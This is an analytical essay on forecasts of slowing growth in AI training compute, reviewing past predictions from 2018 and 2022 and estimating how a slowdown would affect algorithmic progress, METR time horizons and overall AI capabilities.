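Another 2025 forecast from Epoch AI, in its essay on lead times, was that 5x growth could last only one or two more years. Read literally, that means the slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027. But the forecast assumed that growth in companies' total compute would slow, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has kept growing quickly.

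If the slowdown in company compute began now, the essay's estimate would still be reasonable. Suppose lead times cut a company's spending growth to 1.8x a year while chips kept improving 1.49x a year, so its compute grew 2.7x a year. The share of the company's chips needed for a training run growing 5x a year would then rise 1.9x a year. Starting from the 16% that the trend implies for OpenAI in December 2026, that share would reach a third after 1.2 years and half after 1.8. The largest past runs appear to have used between a third and a half of their companies' chips, so growth would have to slow during 2028.

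In May 2026 Epoch AI predicted that within a few years frontier developers' compute would grow more slowly, or those developers would dominate the industry, or both. The forecast covers a developer's total compute, not just its largest training run. Epoch didn't give an exact date, but if the two leading developers' compute grows 4x a year and the world's stock grows 2.6x, they run out of new chips to buy in 2029.

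Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, reached a similar date by looking at cost. GPT-4 was trained in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s, and 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips were planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The speed of the largest training system would therefore have grown about 160-fold, or 3.55x a year, while its cost grew 2.35x a year. If that cost growth continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered $140 billion barely plausible and thought companies probably couldn't afford $770 billion unless AI became far more capable.

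After companies stopped increasing their budgets, the speed of a training system would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, which Nesov put at 1.4x a year. Training compute would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but at the slower rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050.

This forecast agrees well with the calculations based on chips. The 2028 system Nesov projected would be as fast as about 15 million H100s, which is 11% of the stock projected for the end of 2027 and 4% of the stock projected for the end of 2028. The developer would therefore approach a 10% share ceiling at about the same time as its budget limit. The system would also need about four times the capacity expected at Meta's Hyperion data centre in January 2028, so it would almost certainly have to span several sites.

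The forecasts differ more about how fast training compute would grow after the slowdown. Under the share argument, it would grow about 2.5x a year, assuming that world spending on chips continues to rise. Nesov forecasts 1.4x, assuming that spending on the largest system stops rising. Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic's financing makes an early slowdown to 1.4x less likely, but it is weak evidence on whether companies could afford a $770 billion system in 2030.

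If total spending on AI chips stopped growing, the stock's growth would slow to 1.4x a year only gradually. If the stock had been growing 2.5x a year and additions then grew only 1.4x a year, the stock would grow 1.8x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and about 1.5x in the third. A developer that kept a constant share of the world's chips, old and new, could increase its training compute at those rates. Nesov's calculation is instead for a new system bought with a fixed budget.

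A commenter on Nesov's essay used the same growth rates as AI 2027's compute forecast and estimated training growth of 3.4x a year for the next three years, close to Nesov's 3.55x. The commenter expected growth to slow to 1.56x a year once a single run's share of the world's chips stopped rising, with chip production growing 1.3x a year and chips improving 1.2x a year.

The commenter also suggested that chip designers' profit margins would collapse when demand slowed, making chips cheaper. Nesov replied that removing these margins might cut the cost of a training system by 60% at most. At 1.4x annual growth, that would shorten the 22 years by 2.8. If prices fell before 2029, the saving would speed up the earlier growth and make the later slowdown sharper.

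### The predictions of 2018

People have argued before that training compute was growing too fast to last. In May 2018, OpenAI's influential analysis "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned to play Go.

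OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years. The largest runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computing hardware. Most neural network computation went to inference, so companies could move existing chips to training. Like Epoch AI in 2025, OpenAI argued that training runs had plenty of room to grow because they used a small share of the total. It acknowledged that cost would eventually limit how many chips a developer could use. Its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to last another five years.

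In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated how soon the trend would become unaffordable. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Even with computation getting cheaper, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company might spend $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, on one experiment, and the US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP.

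The calculation has the same form as the formula for the time left before a run reaches its share ceiling:

years left = years per tenfold increase in cost × log₁₀(maximum cost / present cost)

For a company, the factor is 2,000, whose base-10 logarithm is 3.3, so the trend could continue for 3.7 to 4.6 years. Carey made a small algebraic error in combining the growth rates, and the corrected range is 3.5 to 4.2 years. A government could continue the trend for five to six years. If specialised chips made computation another 1,000 times cheaper, it could last three or four years longer. Carey therefore concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years and might end sooner.

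OpenAI's trend ended almost immediately. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a post from early 2021, found that training compute for the largest run had doubled less than once since 2018, after doubling about ten times in the three years before that. To catch up with the trend, a developer would have needed a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $200 million to $1.5 billion.

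Companies could have afforded some of that growth, so Carey's spending limit did not cause the slowdown. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers were still catching up with the available computing power before 2018. Their early experiments were small, and adding chips was easy. Runs above roughly 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to obtain.

The earlier trend also looked steeper because it ended with AlphaGo Zero, an outlier. That system took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, according to the figure Carey used. If training compute had grown 10x a year from AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017, a run in July 2025 would have taken about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Grok 4, released that month, took nearly 20,000 times less. Training compute grew only 2.8x a year between the two systems.

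In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel drew a more pessimistic lesson from OpenAI's data. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, each increase had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was harder to sustain. Garfinkel noted that researchers in other fields usually treat rapidly rising inputs as a bad sign. Pharmaceutical companies, for example, have worried about spending ever more on research without developing new drugs any faster. Garfinkel argued that AI progress would probably slow fairly soon, at a disappointing level, unless something major changed.

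Compute growth slowed, as Garfinkel expected, but it was still fast enough to take the field from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and AI did not stall at a disappointing level. Garfinkel was right that the earlier growth rate was unsustainable, but he could not infer from that how much developers would achieve at a lower one.

### The prediction of 2022

The clearest predecessor of the argument about the world's chip stock is *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Lohn and Musser projected OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time forward and compared the result with costs and the number of available chips. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might already have broken.

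At the prices of the time, the largest run on the trend would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would have cost about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 more than the annual output of the US economy. Even if the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass US output by May 2027, only 11 months later.

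Lohn and Musser then estimated that about 35 million AI accelerators, or specialised chips, reached data centres each year. Had the trend continued, a single model released at the end of 2025 would have needed all of these chips for three years. They acknowledged that their count was rough, but a tenfold error would have moved the date by only one year.

They almost certainly counted far too many chips, partly because they assumed that the data centre business's share of Nvidia's chips matched its share of revenue. At the speed they assumed for each chip, one year's supply would have totalled 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Epoch AI's count of all Nvidia's AI chips three years later, at the end of 2024, totals only 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The error made the trend look more sustainable than it was, so correcting it would have strengthened their conclusion.

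Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling trend couldn't last, and that growth would slow rather than end abruptly. The trend implied a training run of almost 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2021, more than Gemini 1.0 Ultra used two years later. They were less accurate in expecting progress to depend more on efficient algorithms and specialised applications, and in thinking that communication between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Developers found ways to coordinate many more chips, and training compute kept growing about 5x a year.

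### What the record implies

In both cases the critics were right about the growth rate they examined, but their dates were only the latest points at which it could end. The 10x trend ended well before developers ran out of money or chips. The 5x trend could also end before the run share reaches any of the ceilings in the table, because of a shortage of large sites, a better use for the chips or a loss of interest in larger runs.

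Slower growth also pushes the dates back. If Carey's calculation uses the 4.2x annual growth that Epoch AI found after 2018, companies reach the $20 billion limit between 2024 and 2027 instead of by early 2023. A run of the size that today's trend implies for December 2026 would cost perhaps $3 billion to $11 billion, so companies may not have reached the limit yet.

That limit has since become much less meaningful because the largest technology companies now spend far more than $20 billion a year on computing. Carey based it on the research budgets of 2018, and investors later funded much larger ones. Nesov's judgement that a $770 billion system is unaffordable could prove wrong for the same reason. A share of the world's chips is a firmer limit, since no amount of money can raise it above 100%, but estimates of a practical ceiling, such as 10% or 26%, could still be wrong.

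Extrapolating a slower trend is also difficult. Epoch AI calculated that a forecaster using data from before GPT-3's release would have found that training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the largest ones. Over five years, those rates differ by a factor of almost 50. Training compute then grew about 5x a year, but a forecaster in 2020 had no clear reason to choose that rate over the other two.

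The conclusion that growth has to slow is as strong as it was in 2022, but the date is much less certain because the two growth rates are now closer together. A tenfold error in the number of chips moved Lohn and Musser's date by about a year. With training compute growing 5x a year, the same error would move the date by 3.3 years if the stock grows 2.5x a year, and by 4.5 years if it grows 3x.

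## What slower growth in training compute would mean for AI capabilities

Developers improve AI models both by using more compute and by getting more out of each operation. Slower growth in training compute would therefore take away only part of recent progress. Effective compute combines the two sources:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computation today's methods and data need to reach a given result than those of a base year did. If it doubles, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model as good as one that used to take 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

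Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, an efficiency gain of roughly 3x a year. With training compute growing 5x a year, effective compute (training compute multiplied by efficiency) grows roughly 15x. If growth in training compute falls to 2.5x a year, effective compute grows roughly 7.5x. A 1,000-fold increase in effective compute then takes about 3.4 years instead of 2.6, a delay of less than a year.

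This example assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace. If algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. The table compares the two cases. In the last two columns, the logarithm of algorithmic growth falls by the same percentage as the logarithm of compute growth. The bottom row uses the 1.4x rate that Nesov forecast for a world in which spending on the largest system stops rising.

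| Growth of training compute | Effective growth, algorithms still improving 3x | Years to 1,000-fold | Effective growth, algorithms slowing too | Years to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 15x | 2.6 | 15x | 2.6 |
| 2.5x | 7.5x | 3.4 | 4.7x | 4.5 |
| 1.4x | 4.2x | 4.8 | 1.8x | 12.2 |

### Does algorithmic progress need more compute?

Researchers test new methods by training models with them, so compute limits how many ideas they can try and at what scale. According to Epoch AI's essay on lead times, slower growth in compute would therefore probably make new algorithms harder to find.

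Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found a weaker link between compute and algorithmic progress. Barnett listed 36 innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one. Half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. Among those that needed substantial resources, the requirement doubled each year. The compute stock is expected to grow faster, at 2.5x a year, so it could still support such experiments after training growth slowed. But the half possible under the cap may have produced much less than half of the gains. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concluded that the most important advances tend to depend on compute.

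A limit on the size of the largest training run need not reduce the compute available for experiments. If a developer's total compute grows more slowly, it will have less for both than it would have had otherwise. But if the developer limits its largest run because experiments are a better use of the chips, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5, algorithms could improve faster.

Compute can also matter because some methods only show their full advantage in large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Most of the later refinements they tested gave small gains that did not grow with scale.

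By one estimate, extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, algorithms had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. Switching to transformers and better balancing the size of a model with the amount of text it learns from accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more as runs grow. In small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. Some of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may therefore have come from growing compute, and that part would slow when compute growth slowed.

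This is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the experiments did not cover better data or reinforcement learning. Davidson (2026) also argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect on current estimates is small if companies measure their progress every few months. When training compute grows 5x a year, it grows only 1.5x in three months, so little of the measured gain can come from larger runs. But Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data.

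This evidence supports neither extreme in the table. If training compute grows 2.5x a year, algorithmic progress would probably slow somewhat, so effective compute would grow between 4.7x and 7.5x a year.

### Time horizons under a slowdown

Effective compute describes what goes into a model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts what models can do, using a measure called time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months.

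Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon depends on effective compute:

growth of time horizon = *k* × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Growth here means the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, and *k* is a constant. They estimated *k* at about 0.45 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of different sizes trained with the same methods. With that value, a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. For the time horizon to double every seven months, effective compute has to grow about 14x a year, close to the 15x in the example above.

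The second part describes how developers find better algorithms. Progress depends on the compute they use for experiments and becomes harder as the easy ideas run out. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If growth in training and experimental compute slows by the same fraction, growth in the time horizon does too, so halving both compute growth rates halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

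Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these projections, AI systems would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% reliability seven years later than on that trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

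The delays could be even longer. The Llama and Qwen results suggest that extra compute may lengthen the time horizon less and less as models grow. Including this effect in the forecast raises the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

In the same model, a fall in compute growth from 5x to 2.5x a year would lengthen the doubling time from seven months to about twelve. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, the doubling time would be a little over nine months.

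The forecast starts from the doubtful assumption that the time horizon grew at a constant rate through 2025. Epoch AI found that the trend sped up by 40% in October 2024, and that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match.

The length of the tasks is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every seven months, an error that large would move the date of a milestone by about eight months.

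The main model's larger weakness is its assumption that only compute produces new algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers contribute too, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year. In that version, halving compute growth slowed growth in the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems that do research could increase the supply of research labour much faster than hiring does. By that version's figures, if compute growth fell from 5x to 2.5x a year, research labour would have to grow about 2.3x a year to keep algorithms improving at the old pace, and 6.7x a year to make up for the whole slowdown. These figures hold only if extra researchers, human or AI, can keep making up for missing experiments, which nobody has shown.

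### OpenAI's pretraining record

The strongest recent evidence of faster progress comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining. Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in a test text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower value means the model predicts the text better.

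GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. The small drop from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to a rise from 40% to 47% in the probability a model typically assigns to the correct token.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham got their sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate.

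Ordinary growth in compute cannot explain such a change. Over a small range, multiplying effective compute by a given factor lowers the loss by roughly the same amount each time, so for the loss to fall seven times as fast, the yearly growth factor must be raised to the seventh power. If OpenAI's effective pretraining compute had been growing 15x a year before 2026, it would now have to grow 170 million-fold a year. A current rate of 15x a year would imply growth of only about 1.5x a year before 2026.

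The second possibility is much easier to believe. OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The second possibility also fits gw's explanation that OpenAI was catching up after failed attempts at larger runs. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 between GPT-4's release and November 2026 averages about 0.04 a year, which may be a better guide to the long-run pace than 0.156.

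Better algorithms and data may still have contributed a great deal. The chart doesn't show training compute, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of better algorithms and data from that of larger runs. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against FLOP. The faster trend also covers less than a year. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, so a model trained on more code could score better without improving as much at other things. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

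The record is therefore good evidence that pretraining can still improve quickly, but weak evidence that it can do so without more compute. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If most of them reduced the compute a model needs, they could outweigh a slowdown in hardware.

### Progress outside pretraining

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models became far more capable while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from post-training and from teaching models to reason before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149.

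Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would escape such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, AI would keep improving at about half speed even if pretraining stopped getting better.

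Reinforcement learning also requires compute, however, and post-training cannot keep outgrowing the rest of the run. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did in late 2025, but that neither company has sped up twice. Anthropic may therefore have sped up by moving to large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. If so, part of the recent speed came from using a new method at scale for the first time, which a developer can do only once.

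Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because developers had not trained their models for those conditions.

### Inference and many separate runs

The ceiling on run share limits how much compute can go into making one model, but not how much people can use the model afterwards. A developer can spread copies of it over any number of sites and suppliers, so inference can keep growing with the developer's total compute after its largest run has stopped taking a larger share.

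More inference can also make a given model more capable, because the model can reason for longer or several copies can work on the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it also required much more inference. Li estimates that capacity for running AI agents has also recently grown faster than the compute stock.

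A developer can divide reinforcement learning in a similar way. Suppose it trains ten specialised models at once, each on 1% of the world's AI compute. Together they use 10% of the stock, but no single run comes near a 10% ceiling. Combining what the models learned into one model would take further training. Separate runs are therefore better suited to covering more kinds of work than to producing one much stronger model.

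Developers still need chips for inference and separate runs, which leaves fewer for the largest run. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's stock of AI compute, their total compute can grow no faster than that stock.

Even so, Epoch AI expects no sudden halt if frontier compute slows around 2029, partly because chips will keep improving. In the table's most pessimistic case, where training compute grows 1.4x a year and algorithmic progress also slows, effective compute still grows 1.8x a year. Developers would then need twelve years for an increase that now takes them less than three.
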